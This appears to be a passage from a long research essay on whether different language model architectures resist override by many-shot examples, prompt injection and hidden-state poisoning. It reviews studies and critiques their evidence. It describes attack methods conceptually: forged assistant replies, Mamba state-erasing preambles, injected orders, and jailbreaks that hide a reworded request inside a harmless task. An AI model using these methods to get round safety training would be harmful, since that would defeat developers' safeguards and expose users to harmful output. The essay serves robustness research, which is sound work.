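Safety training might also increase the evidence that each example carries. Wolf and colleagues looked for this effect in Meta's Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract the model's true bad component, so they approximated it with a copy of the model fine-tuned on statements expressing an undesirable trait. Text sampled from the copy made the safety-trained chat model express the trait within a few sentences; the fitted curve implied about three. The estimated β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained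 model. In the example above, a fivefold increase in evidence would cut the 28 examples to about six, fewer than the 14 needed before the training improved. Wolf and colleagues present the effect of safety training on evidence only as a conjecture, and they formatted the text differently for the two models, which may have affected the comparison.

The paper extends the theorem to some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps, but the attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the system prompt's. In the Llama experiment, adding a system prompt delayed misalignment by about a sentence. A developer can also sample n replies and keep the best, but this adds only (log n)/β to the length of the prompt the attacker needs. If β is 0.5 nats per example, the attacker would need about nine more examples to overcome a choice among 100 replies.

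In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker has to write more than in one long prompt. This may be one reason attackers forge the assistant's replies. Forged replies replace evidence for the good component with evidence for the bad one.

### Assumptions a new design could break

A finite probability of bad behaviour isn't enough for the theorem to apply, although the paper's abstract describes the result, within the limits of the framework, as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. Suppose a model produces an abusive sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever text comes before. No prompt can make abuse more likely. The probability of n abusive sentences in a row is 10^(−6n), which eventually falls below any fixed α, so the model has no component that stays abusive, and the weight of the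 bad component is zero in the sense the theorem requires.

So it would be enough for a designer to ensure that bad outputs, while still possible, stayed isolated accidents and never became a character that the context could bring out. This is still difficult, because pretraining largely teaches a model to continue in character. The designer could try to remove bad characters from the training data, but a model that knew nothing of fraudsters would be poor at spotting fraud or writing a crime novel, which would be a version of Millière's trade-off.

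A design could also cap the total evidence a prompt can supply. If the first bad example added 0.5 nats and each later one half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 1 nat. A prior of 0.001 would rise to about 0.0027 and stay there, however long the prompt. But the evidence has to weaken quickly enough. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power of the prompt's length n and does so more slowly than 1/n. The many-shot power law appears to be at that boundary. Once the harmful reply is likely, the law corresponds to the nth example adding evidence roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum of these amounts grows very slowly but without limit.

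Such a limit would have to apply only to evidence about which norms to follow, or it would also restrict legitimate learning. Nobody has shown that changing the layers alone can separate that evidence from the rest of what a model learns from its context.

The remaining possibility is to stop the context, or at least any text an attacker can write, from distinguishing the components. The theorem treats the prompt and the reply as though the same source had written both, so every bad sentence in the prompt is evidence about the model's own character. A person reading a stranger's letter, however, treats it as evidence about the stranger. If a model could reliably tell who had written each sentence, it could use a document's contents without taking on the author's character. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already seems to do some of this.

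Of the three possibilities, this one probably costs the least usefulness, but it has the same limits as perfect role labels.

### Is the transformer to blame?

Young (2025), in *Token Democracy*, argues that the weakness comes from the transformer itself, because it processes all tokens as equals. Safety instructions and attacks both enter the network as tokens and pass through the same attention and feedforward layers, and nothing in the architecture gives the instructions a higher status. Training can teach the model to prefer the instructions, but Young calls this a preference rather than a constraint, because it makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible.

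"Equal" here describes how tokens are processed, not how much influence they have. Attention computes a score for each token and turns the scores into weights with softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If one token scores 5 and another scores 0, the first gets over 99% of the weight. A trained transformer can therefore give a safety instruction far more influence than the text around it. Young's formal definition allows this, since it excludes only priority built in before any learning.

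Young then claims, in an "Adversarial Override" theorem, that for any safety instruction p and any behaviour B, there is an adversarial input n′ that makes B more likely than p followed by some harmless request would. Read literally, this claim is quite weak, because it compares the adversarial input without the safety instruction to a harmless request with it. Almost any model that responds to its input would satisfy the theorem, since a direct request for an insult will usually produce more insults than a request for a recipe.

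Young needs the stronger claim that an attack exists even when the safety instruction is in the context. The paper's argument for its theorem appears under the heading "Conjecture", and Young acknowledges that it is "not a formal mathematical proof". One step relies on transformers being universal approximators, meaning that with suitable weights they can represent a vast range of functions from input to output. That range includes functions whose output always complies with the safety instruction, so universal approximation can't show that a successful attack must exist.

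It is still true, and important, that nothing in a transformer's structure guarantees the instruction's priority, but this doesn't show that training must fail. Nothing in the structure guarantees correct French grammar either, and models write French well. However, nobody is searching for the one sentence in a billion that breaks the grammar, while attackers do search for inputs that defeat a safety measure. Young points out that an attacker needs only one input that works, so the measure has to hold against every possible input. A preference that holds almost always may not be enough against a determined attacker.

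The argument also applies to models without attention. A plain state space model applies the same kind of update to every token it reads and gives no token built-in status based on its source, so it too would treat tokens equally by Young's definition. The fault, if it is one, lies in feeding instructions and data into a network as one undifferentiated sequence. Young suggests remedies such as a privileged channel for instructions, safety layers that training can't alter, and separate modules for writing an answer and checking it. None of these requires replacing attention, so they fit this explanation better than they fit the paper's focus on transformers.

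### Hijacked learning in small models

A smaller body of theory studies how an attacker can corrupt in-context learning itself, using tasks simple enough to analyse exactly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each task had a hidden list of 20 numbers, w, and the context held 40 examples, each pairing an input x with the correct output w·x. The model had to predict the output for a new input. The attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer by replacing some of the examples.

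For a simplified transformer with one layer and no softmax, they proved that replacing a single example is enough to force any answer at all. The reason is easy to see in the gradient descent formula from the earlier discussion of virtual fine-tuning, which such a model does carry out in this setting. Starting from W = 0, and leaving aside a fixed rescaling, the prediction is

(1/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

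The prediction is a sum with one term for each example. If the clean examples contribute 3 and the attacker wants a prediction of 50, he chooses a label that makes his own example contribute 47. The learning rule has no step that detects and discards an example very different from the others.

Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line, has a similar weakness even though it involves no neural network. In this setting at least, the vulnerability comes from a learning rule that doesn't discount unreliable data, and any architecture that learned the same rule would share it.

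Standard transformers of the GPT-2 type were also vulnerable, though not in quite the same way. An attacker could usually hijack an eight-layer model by changing the input of one example, but generally had to change several examples if they could alter only the labels. Attacks designed from the gradient descent formula made these models less accurate but didn't produce the attacker's chosen answer. Attacks designed for the transformers also worked poorly on least squares. These results are further evidence that ordinary transformers don't learn from context by simple gradient descent, even on the task where that theory began.

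Attacks built for one larger model often failed on another with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starting weights. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned different algorithms for the same task. If so, architecture only partly determines how a model learns from its context, and a comparison of two architectures should use several training runs of each.

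The same experiments show that training can make in-context learning more robust. Anwar and colleagues generated attacks against the model during training and taught it to answer correctly anyway. Models trained against three altered examples also became significantly more robust against seven altered examples. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Ordinary accuracy fell moderately when the attacks altered labels and very little when they altered inputs. This is a small counterexample to the idea that robustness must severely damage usefulness, although regression is an easier problem because it has a definite right answer.

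### Do depth and longer contexts help?

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler attack in which every statement in the context is true. GPT-2 correctly completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". If the context first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball, the model answers "basketball" instead. The 12-layer version switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

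To explain this, Li and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. Its training tasks resemble one another, so it can memorise a typical answer as well as learn from the context. The attacker repeats an example that is very close to the test input but just across the class boundary, so its correct label is the opposite one. The prediction depends on the balance between what the model has memorised and what the context suggests, much like the balance between prior and evidence in the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. In the analysis, each layer performs one step of gradient descent. A deeper model takes more and smaller steps, and the misleading examples distort its prediction less. Robust accuracy depends on depth, the length of the training contexts and the number of misleading examples.

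Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from depth. The two results may be compatible, because the attackers differ. Li and colleagues' attacker repeats one true statement, and the model can use an answer it has memorised. Anwar and colleagues' attacker optimises the altered examples against the particular model, and the hidden numbers average zero across tasks, so there is nothing useful to memorise. Depth might help against misleading context that nobody has tuned to the model, but do little against an attacker who adapts. The GPT-2 comparison also doesn't isolate depth, because the deeper versions are wider and have more parameters.

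Anwar and colleagues found that a model's resistance depends on the share of the context the attacker controls. Models with longer contexts resisted better when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but length made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion. In a many-shot attack, the attacker writes nearly all of the context, so a longer window gives the attacker more room without adding honest examples.

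### What carries over to large models

These results transfer only partly to large language models, and the effect of size may even reverse. Larger Claude 2.0 models succumbed to many-shot attacks after fewer examples, whereas Li and colleagues' deeper models needed more examples to be misled. The tasks differ, because a model that keeps answering "tennis" is sticking to a memorised fact, while a many-shot attack gives the model a pattern to learn.

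The result on adversarial training is encouraging, but Anthropic's training against many-shot attacks barely changed the exponent. Anwar and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into a task as simple as linear regression.

A more basic difference between regression and many-shot attacks is what counts as an error. In regression, the altered examples are false data about a hidden rule, and a good statistician would try to discard them as outliers. In a many-shot attack, the bad examples are the majority, and a model that continues the pattern has inferred it correctly. A learning rule that discarded outliers would keep the bad examples and might remove the one good refusal among them. To resist the attack, the model needs a standard that doesn't come from the examples, and it must keep applying that standard however many examples contradict it.

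## Are state space models and hybrids harder to override?

A model that forgot bad examples as it read them might resist a many-shot attack without having a firmer standard of conduct. State space models are the obvious candidates because they compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory. But the developer's instructions go into the same memory, usually before anything else, so the model might forget them too, which could help the attacker.

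### A memory that never grows

Mamba, the best-known state space language model, reads tokens in order. Each layer keeps an array of numbers, called its state, and updates it at every token:

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

Here x_t is the layer's representation of the current token, and h_(t−1) and h_t are the states before and after the layer processes that token. A_t sets how much of the old state remains, and B_t sets how much of the current token the layer adds. The layer computes its output, C_t·h_t, from the new state and keeps no copy of the old one.

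Older state space models used the same A and B for every token. Mamba is "selective", meaning it computes them from each token. The main control is a positive number Δ_t, often called the gate. For a single entry of the state, A_t equals exp(Δ_t·A), where A is a negative number that stays fixed after training. If A = −1, then with a gate of 0.01 the entry keeps 99% of its old value and takes in very little of the new token. With a gate of 3, it keeps 5%, and the new token largely replaces what was there. A well-trained layer could use this to skip filler and store a phone number.

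An attention layer stores a separate record of every earlier token and can retrieve any of them, so it doesn't have to discard anything. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) treats this record as a state that grows with the text. The paper compares networks trained with ordinary attention to networks trained with linear attention, a close relative of Mamba's mechanism that has a fixed-size state. With contexts of 32 tokens, the two did equally well for the same number of training updates. With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, the attention networks had a state 256 times larger and predicted the text better. So a fixed-size state loses some useful information, and it might also lose some of what an attacker needs.

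### Do these models learn from their context?

Examples can override a model only if it learns in context, and for a while it was unclear how many designs besides the transformer would. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, followed by one that the network had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising labels. In many sequences the final character also appeared among the first eight, so the network could look up its label there instead. The researchers then tested the networks on unseen characters with arbitrary labels, so that only looking up the label would work.

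The transformer learned to look up answers when the same characters recurred in clusters in the training data and many characters were rare. Two recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters never did better than chance, even after a wide search for better training settings. They were also worse than the transformer at memorising, so they hadn't simply learned to memorise the answers instead.

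A year later, *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) found nearly the opposite. All thirteen architectures it tested learned in context, including Mamba and the kinds of recurrent network that had failed before. The tasks included recalling which symbols were paired, clustering points and linear regression. After 31 examples of a linear rule, Mamba predicted about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

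The disagreement probably comes from how the two groups trained their networks. Lee and colleagues generated a new rule for nearly every training sequence, so memorising was useless and training rewarded in-context learning directly. In the earlier experiment, memorising also helped, and in-context learning had to emerge as a by-product. Lee and colleagues also found that the older recurrent networks did well only with a few combinations of settings. Architecture seems to affect how easily a network comes to learn in context more than whether it can.

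Nobody trains a language model on pure in-context learning tasks, so experiments on real language models are stronger evidence. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares Mamba, its successor Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The state space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but lagged on tasks that depend on copying or on learning from examples in the prompt, such as exam questions preceded by five worked examples.

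In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy rises when its prompt contains examples. They compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Averaged over five benchmarks and several model sizes, Mamba gained 38% as much accuracy as Pythia, and Mamba-2 gained 82% as much. After instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests and good responses, the figures were as high as 81% for Mamba and 132% for Mamba-2.

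These percentages compare gains, not accuracy, so a model that starts with low accuracy can still score well. But they suggest that the early gap was partly due to training. This matters for override by example because the models people attack have nearly always had instruction tuning.

Newer work distinguishes two kinds of in-context learning. State space models are weak at retrieving one particular item from a long text, but they can be very good at accumulating statistics. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), models predict a sequence in which each symbol depends on the previous one or few, with probabilities they have to estimate as they read. A single-layer Mamba learned to do this almost optimally, but a single-layer transformer couldn't. Gelada and colleagues found something similar in ordinary text. When they limited attention to a 32-token window, predictions stopped improving after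 about 100 tokens of context, whereas predictions with linear attention kept improving across all 1,024.

A many-shot attack probably depends more on the model's ability to accumulate statistics across examples than on its ability to retrieve a particular one. Anthropic's attack with mixed examples worked even though the examples contained no relevant answer to retrieve. State space models have no obvious weakness at inferring what kind of assistant a set of dialogues portrays.

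### Pushing out the old state

A fixed memory also gives an attacker a target that an ordinary transformer doesn't have. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that a short stretch of text can erase most of the earlier context from Mamba's state.

The argument follows from the recurrence. Suppose that every token in the short text multiplies the old state by at most ρ, a number below 1. After L such tokens, what remains of the old state is at most ρ^L times its original size. Meanwhile the last token adds a contribution of its own, of size m. That contribution is larger than everything left of the old state once

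L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/ρ)

where ‖h‖ is the size of the old state. If the old state is 100 times larger than m, and each token keeps 30% of it, four tokens are enough. If each token keeps 90%, it takes 44. In a transformer, by contrast, the records of earlier tokens stay where they were, and a later layer can still consult them.

The result is less alarming than it may look, because every token shrinks the old state a little. In Mamba-2, this holds when the parameters are in their usual range. The attacker needs text that shrinks the old state unusually fast. The inequality also concerns only the state's size, and a small remnant could still hold information that a later layer can read.

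Halloran and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result and presented it as an advantage. They showed that a small disturbance to a Mamba layer's state doesn't grow as the layer processes more text, which makes the model tolerant of rounding errors. But the difference between a state that contains a safety instruction and one that doesn't is also a disturbance, so the same mathematics allows it to fade.

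*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) proposes using this contraction to flag jailbreaks, with a small state space classifier attached to a language model. For a simplified version with a fixed A, Thapliyal proves that if every step shrinks the state, small changes to the input can change the classifier's output only by a bounded amount. The guarantee covers slight shifts in how the tokens are represented, not the thousands of new tokens that a many-shot attack adds. It also applies only to the detector, so it gives no reason to expect the language model itself to resist the attack.

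### How much did Mamba forget?

To measure forgetting, Le Mercier and colleagues built a retrieval test from 120 abstracts of recent machine learning papers. A model reads one abstract, then in some cases a short hostile text, then up to six unrelated abstracts. It then answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Seven hostile texts that an attacker could write without access to the model cut Mamba-2.8b's score by 62% on average.

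The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was, because Mamba's score was low even without an attack. It scored 0.242, which corresponds to 62% of answers correct when guessing gives 50%. Under attack, its average score fell to about 0.09, or roughly 55% correct. Statistical tests found a real drop in accuracy for five of the seven texts, of 5 to 8 percentage points each.

Part of this forgetting happened without any instruction to forget. In a larger set of tests, the most effective text lowered Mamba's score by 7.5 points, and a version with a harmless message in the same form lowered it by 5.4. This differs from override by instruction, which requires the model to follow an instruction, and from override by example, since the text demonstrates nothing. The model loses information, and it would presumably lose a rule in the same way.

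To show that the recurrence is responsible, the researchers compared Mamba with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. That is the right kind of control, but Pythia scored only 0.033 without an attack, and its average rose slightly to about 0.05 under attack. Because Pythia retained almost nothing even without an attack, we can't tell from this comparison whether an attack would have made it forget.

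Le Mercier and colleagues saw this problem and added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.0 without an attack and at least 0.983 under one. This shows that a capable transformer can resist these texts. But SmolLM3 had been instruction-tuned and Mamba hadn't, so the comparison changes both the training and the architecture. The researchers say they know of no open, instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, and they argue from the mechanism instead. Making one for comparison shouldn't take much hardware, since Halloran and colleagues reported fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

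The evidence for the mechanism inside the trained model also has a gap. Saturating the first layer's state was not enough, because texts that did this very thoroughly often caused less forgetting than the handwritten ones. The paper then looks for a second stage in the middle of the network and reports a correlation of −0.97 between retrieval scores and the strength of the signal leaving block 29. The published numbers don't fully support this. One of the seven texts produces the strongest signal yet does little harm. With its corrected score, in the version of the test that ends with a reminder, the correlation is only about −0.1. It returns to −0.97 if that text scores zero, the value that a parsing error would give and that the paper's appendix says to disregard. Without that text, the correlation over the remaining conditions is about −0.94.

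Some separate evidence supports the second stage. Searching directly for texts that strengthened the signal at block 29 produced effective attacks. The same group also built a detector from such internal signals and reports that it finds hostile passages in CVs with few errors.

Mamba-2 held up better against the seven texts, and several of them raised its score. A search aimed specifically at Mamba-2 then tried 95 texts, and 37 of them brought its score to zero. Mamba-2 also started low, answering about 56% of questions correctly without an attack, so a score of zero meant losing about six percentage points of accuracy.

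### What a few attention layers restore

Hybrids are more relevant in practice, because developers who want the speed of a state space model usually keep some attention. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, a hybrid with 7% attention layers closely matched or beat the transformer on average over 23 long-context tasks. If a few attention layers restore retrieval, they should also protect against overwriting, since attention can recover what the state has lost.

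Le Mercier and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, scored at least 0.99 under all seven handwritten texts. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without an attack and between 0.900 and 1.000 under six of the texts. The seventh lowered its score to 0.683, a drop from about 95% of answers correct to 84%. Nobody has yet searched for texts aimed at Nemotron in particular, so its resistance to an adaptive attack is unknown.

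Jamba's score did collapse to zero under one text that the researchers found by automated optimisation. The same text brought Pythia to zero, and Pythia has no recurrent state to overwrite. Le Mercier and colleagues think the text probably causes a mixed failure that isn't specific to recurrence. Three instruction-tuned transformers and Nemotron resisted it. Jamba's collapse is therefore weak evidence about hybrids as a class.

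The experiment closest to misalignment injected an order into text that a model was supposed to process, with and without a preamble like those that had made Mamba forget. The table shows how often the injection succeeded, averaged over three tasks. The middle column shows results with only the part of the preamble that accounts for most of the effect in Mamba.

| Model | Order alone | With the main component | With the full preamble |
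|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 49.0% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 40.3% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 27.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% |

Jamba was the easiest to hijack in every column, and the full preamble raised its hijacking rate by half. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that overwriting makes hybrids more open to prompt injection. The middle column makes this doubtful, because the main component multiplied Jamba's rate by 1.46 but did the same to the larger Llama's. That Llama did better against the full preamble because another component made it more resistant, as the researchers acknowledge. Jamba was also more vulnerable before any attempt at overwriting. The three models differed in training data and safety training, and the results can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the layers.

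The overwriting study gives no sign that hybrids resist override by instruction better than transformers, and only a weak sign that they resist it worse. The best available evidence on override by example comes from Qwen3-Next 80B, a hybrid from Alibaba. Three of every four layers in this model use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses attention. In the persona experiment by Berczi and colleagues, it shifted along the same kind of S-shaped curve as the transformers.

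Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones, as Qwen3-Next does, doesn't remove the failure. Qwen3-Next shifted less than Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-OSS 120B, a transformer, shifted less than either, so the ranking doesn't follow layer type. The hybrid design may have a modest benefit, but these models differ in too many other ways to separate it from the effect of Alibaba's training. How a model with no attention layers would behave remains an open question.

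### Would forgetting blunt a many-shot attack?

A state that fades could in principle limit how much evidence a long prompt can supply, which is one way a design could avoid the conclusion of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. In the earlier example, the prior was 0.001 and each bad example supplied 0.5 nats. If the model retains 90% of its accumulated evidence from one example to the next, the total can never exceed 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5 nats, and the bad character's probability levels off at about 13%, however many examples the attacker adds. If the model retains 95%, the limit is 10 nats and the probability climbs to about 96%, so a small difference in retention would decide whether the attack works.

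The influence of a system prompt would fade in the same way. Suppose its safety instructions start out worth 5 nats against the bad character. At 90% retention per example, they are worth 0.2 nats after 30 examples. The norms from training remain because they are in the weights, but the developer's own rules have almost no effect. An attacker could cause this with any long text, not just bad examples, and a user who talked to a customer service bot all afternoon could do it by accident.

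Developers could repeat the rules throughout the conversation, or place them last. The Ghent results suggest that position may matter. A warning before the abstracts lowered Mamba's score when there was no attack, whereas a reminder just before the questions raised the score whether or not there was an attack. Under attack, the average score was about 0.165 with the reminder and 0.09 without it. But an attacker whose text can come last also benefits from recency.

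This simple calculation probably overstates how much a selective model would forget. Evidence about what sort of speaker is producing the text could in principle take up little memory, perhaps not much more than a running total. A fixed-size state can store that easily, and a gate near zero would preserve it almost indefinitely. Training favors preserving it because it helps predict the rest of a long document. A model could therefore forget every individual dialogue in a many-shot prompt and still retain the fact that the assistant in them complied. If so, forgetting would affect exact details most, such as which file a developer had told the model never to share.

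Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found that Mamba has trouble with such details even when memory size shouldn't be the problem. They gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could have ignored every other entry, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew longer. Following a rule in a system prompt is similar, because the model has to recognise, many pages later, the text that the rule is about.

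The cause was largely that the gates responded too late. A layer's gate depends only on that layer's representation of the current token. This representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly whether an entry was the one requested, and the gates took several more to reflect it. By then, layers that matter for storing the number had already treated it like all the others. When the researchers marked the right entry with one extra word, accuracy on long phone books more than doubled in one of the models. Copying only the gate values for about ten tokens from the marked version into the unmarked one produced nearly the whole improvement.

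In the experiment, a state space model handled text much better when a word marking it as important was right beside it. A developer could use such a marker to keep rules from fading. But the marker was an ordinary word, so an attacker could type it next to his own instructions just as easily.

The original question remains open because none of these experiments measured how the probability of a harmful reply changes as bad examples accumulate in a state space model's context. Le Mercier and colleagues tested forgetting and prompt injection, and the studies of in-context learning used harmless tasks. Someone would need to measure Anthropic's many-shot curve for a state space model and a matched transformer. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b would be a natural pair, but both are base models with no norms to override, so they would first need the same safety training. If the two curves then had similar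 exponents, attention would be an unlikely cause. If Mamba's curve levelled off while its performance on harmless examples kept improving, that would be the first good evidence that the architecture helps.

### Models that train themselves while they read

In a newer family of designs, the memory is itself a small model that learns from the text. In test-time training layers, which Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, the state is the weights of a small network, which the layer updates by gradient descent as tokens arrive. Titans, which Google researchers proposed at the end of 2024, has a similar memory that changes most on unexpected tokens and gradually loses old contents. The main network's weights stay fixed in both designs.

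The simplest version shows what is new. Let the memory be a matrix M that should return a value v when the layer gives it a key k. Linear attention, as Gelada and colleagues write it, just adds the new pair to the memory:

M → M + v·kᵀ

A memory that learns first checks what it would have returned, and corrects the error:

M → M − η(M·k − v)·kᵀ

The second rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η. If M already returns v for the key, M doesn't change. Otherwise the new pair partly overwrites what M had stored under that key.

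Millière's phrase "virtual fine-tuning" literally describes what the layer does in these designs. Shen and colleagues' objection about the order of examples does not apply, because the memory learns from tokens in sequence. If Millière is right to worry about contexts full of bad examples, these designs should be the most exposed to them.

A memory that learns most from surprising input could make this worse. Safety training makes harmful replies improbable, so such a memory might store the first harmful dialogues in a many-shot prompt more strongly than ordinary text. Later dialogues would be less surprising and add less. The effect would then grow quickly at first and slowly afterwards, which resembles the many-shot curve. But this prediction could easily fail, because the memory's error is measured on its own keys and values, which isn't the same as how improbable a reply is under the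 whole model.

The persona result for Qwen3-Next is also relevant to these designs. Most of its layers are Gated DeltaNet, which combines the error-correcting rule above with a gate that lets old memory contents fade. Qwen3-Next is therefore a mild case of a model that trains a memory while it reads, and facts in its context still changed its behavior. Larger learned memories such as those in Titans could behave differently, and a single hybrid with several attention layers is weak evidence about them.

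These designs give a developer a control that ordinary attention lacks, the step size η, which sets how much the memory learns from each token. A developer could set it to zero for web pages and emails, so that the model could still read them without its memory learning from them. The text could still influence the model through any attention layers it has. The developer would also need software that reliably identifies where each token came from. This wouldn't help with a user's own examples, since learning from those is much of the reason to have such a memory.

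How long the memory lasts would also matter. If the software resets it after every conversation, a bad context affects only that conversation. A product that kept the memory to learn a user's habits would carry the damage into later conversations, where the text that caused it would no longer be in the context window to inspect.

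## Are diffusion language models harder to override?

A state space model still writes its answer one token at a time. If it starts by agreeing to a harmful request, it tends to comply in the rest of the answer. Diffusion language models can fill in an answer in any order, and some researchers think this makes them harder to override.

### Writing by filling gaps

LLaDA (eight billion parameters) and Dream (seven billion) are the most studied open diffusion language models. Both are transformers, but they attend to the text on both sides of a token and are trained to restore masked tokens. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model.

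To produce an answer, the software puts a fixed number of mask tokens after the prompt, say 128. The model predicts a token for every masked position at once. The software keeps the few predictions the model is most confident about, turns the others back into masks, and runs the model again on the partly filled text. If it runs 32 passes, it keeps about four new tokens in each. Many diffusion language models work in blocks, finishing one before starting the next.

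Suppose someone asks a diffusion language model when the library closes. The first pass might fill in only "library" and the full stop. The next might add "closes at" between them, and a later pass might add the hour, using the words on both sides of the gap.

Diffusion models can fill in words out of order, which could make them safer. Suppose a disguised request makes an agreeable first word likely. A left-to-right model has to choose its first word before it writes anything else, but a diffusion model can leave the opening masked, settle on a word of refusal further along in the answer, and then choose an opening that fits. Each extra pass also gives the model's safety training another chance to influence the answer.

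### The claim that each pass makes the answer safer

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, gave this intuition a mathematical form. Let x_t be the distribution over possible answers when t passes remain, and let S be the set of safe answers. Their distance to safety is the probability that the answer is not safe:

D(x_t, S) = 1 − P(x_t ∈ S)

They then assume that every pass reduces this distance by some factor α_t, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

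D(x_(t−1), S) ≤ α_t · D(x_t, S)

If an attack has pushed the distance up to at most δ with t* passes left, multiplying the factors together limits the distance at the end:

D(x_0, S) ≤ δ · α_1 · α_2 · … · α_t*

If the factors are small enough, or there are enough of them, the attack's effect nearly disappears. In the worst case, δ = 1, with 32 passes left, the final answer is unsafe at most 3% of the time if every factor is 0.9. If every factor is 0.99, the limit is 72%, which is too high to be reassuring. The proposition follows from the assumption in one line, so its value depends on whether the assumption is true and how small the factors are.

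The experiments gave the idea some support. An attack that uses a model's internal gradients to search for harmful prompts succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, an updated LLaDA, compared with about 50% in another group's work on the left-to-right Llama-3-8B. In LLaDA's half-finished answers, signs of agreement often appeared early and then gave way to a refusal. He and his colleagues tried three attacks that need no access to the model's internals, and all did worse on the diffusion models than on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

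### A bad context survives every pass

One of those three attacks still worked fairly well. It rewords the harmful request and places it inside a larger, harmless-looking task for the model to complete. When He and colleagues tested the two parts separately, rewording alone succeeded 9% of the time on LLaDA, compared with 15% for the plain request. Adding the surrounding task raised the success rate to 63%. The surrounding task without rewording succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 33% on Dream. It also produced unsafe answers from Google's Gemini Diffusion on five of ten prompts, which the researchers had to enter by hand.

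I think the explanation is that the software masks the answer but never the prompt, so every pass reads the same prompt. Repeated passes can correct an unlucky guess, because the other words in the answer and the model's training both count against it. They lack this advantage when the prompt itself makes a harmful answer look like the correct way to finish the task. The technique also came from work on left-to-right models, so the two designs share this weakness.

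He and colleagues explain the failure through their factors. The product of all the factors was well below 1 for the attacks that mostly failed and stayed close to 1 for the attacks that used a surrounding structure. But they estimated each factor by dividing one pass's distance by the previous pass's distance, so the product equals the last distance divided by the first. A product near 1 therefore means only that the model was about as unlikely to refuse at the end as at the beginning, which is the failure they wanted to explain.

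The measurements do show that the factors depend on the prompt. The stepwise reduction therefore describes how the model behaves on prompts that its safety training already handles, not a general property of generating text by unmasking.

### How good is the comparison?

The distance to safety is also hard to measure. In the formal definition, an answer is safe if all its words come from a safe dictionary. In the experiments, an answer counts as safe if it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals, a test that can be badly wrong about harm. On LLaDA, one attack succeeded 66% of the time by a keyword count but only 12% when a model judged the answers. The measured distance might also fall partly because a refusal phrase becomes recognisable only once enough of it is in place. The 9% and 63% are more trustworthy because an evaluator model scored those answers.

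The 16% figure has a different problem, which is that He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 fix its tokens from left to right so that the comparison with left-to-right models would be fair. The model could therefore no longer fill in the opening last, which was one of the main reasons to expect diffusion to help. The 50% figure for Llama-3-8B comes from a separate paper, and that model had different training data and safety training. GPT-4o is an even less suitable control. He and colleagues didn't test a left-to-right model trained on the same data as LLaDA, so their results can't show how much of the difference is due to diffusion.

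In an earlier comparison, *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried two existing attacks on four diffusion models and two left-to-right models, and judged the two groups' resistance "comparable". Dream was consistently the safest of the diffusion models. The two papers also report different results for individual models. On the same benchmark of 100 requests, an attack in which a second model keeps rephrasing the request succeeded on LLaDA-1.5 16% of the time for He and colleagues and 39% for Wen and colleagues. If the choice of settings and judges can more than double a success rate, a moderate gap between two families of models is weak evidence that one is harder to override.

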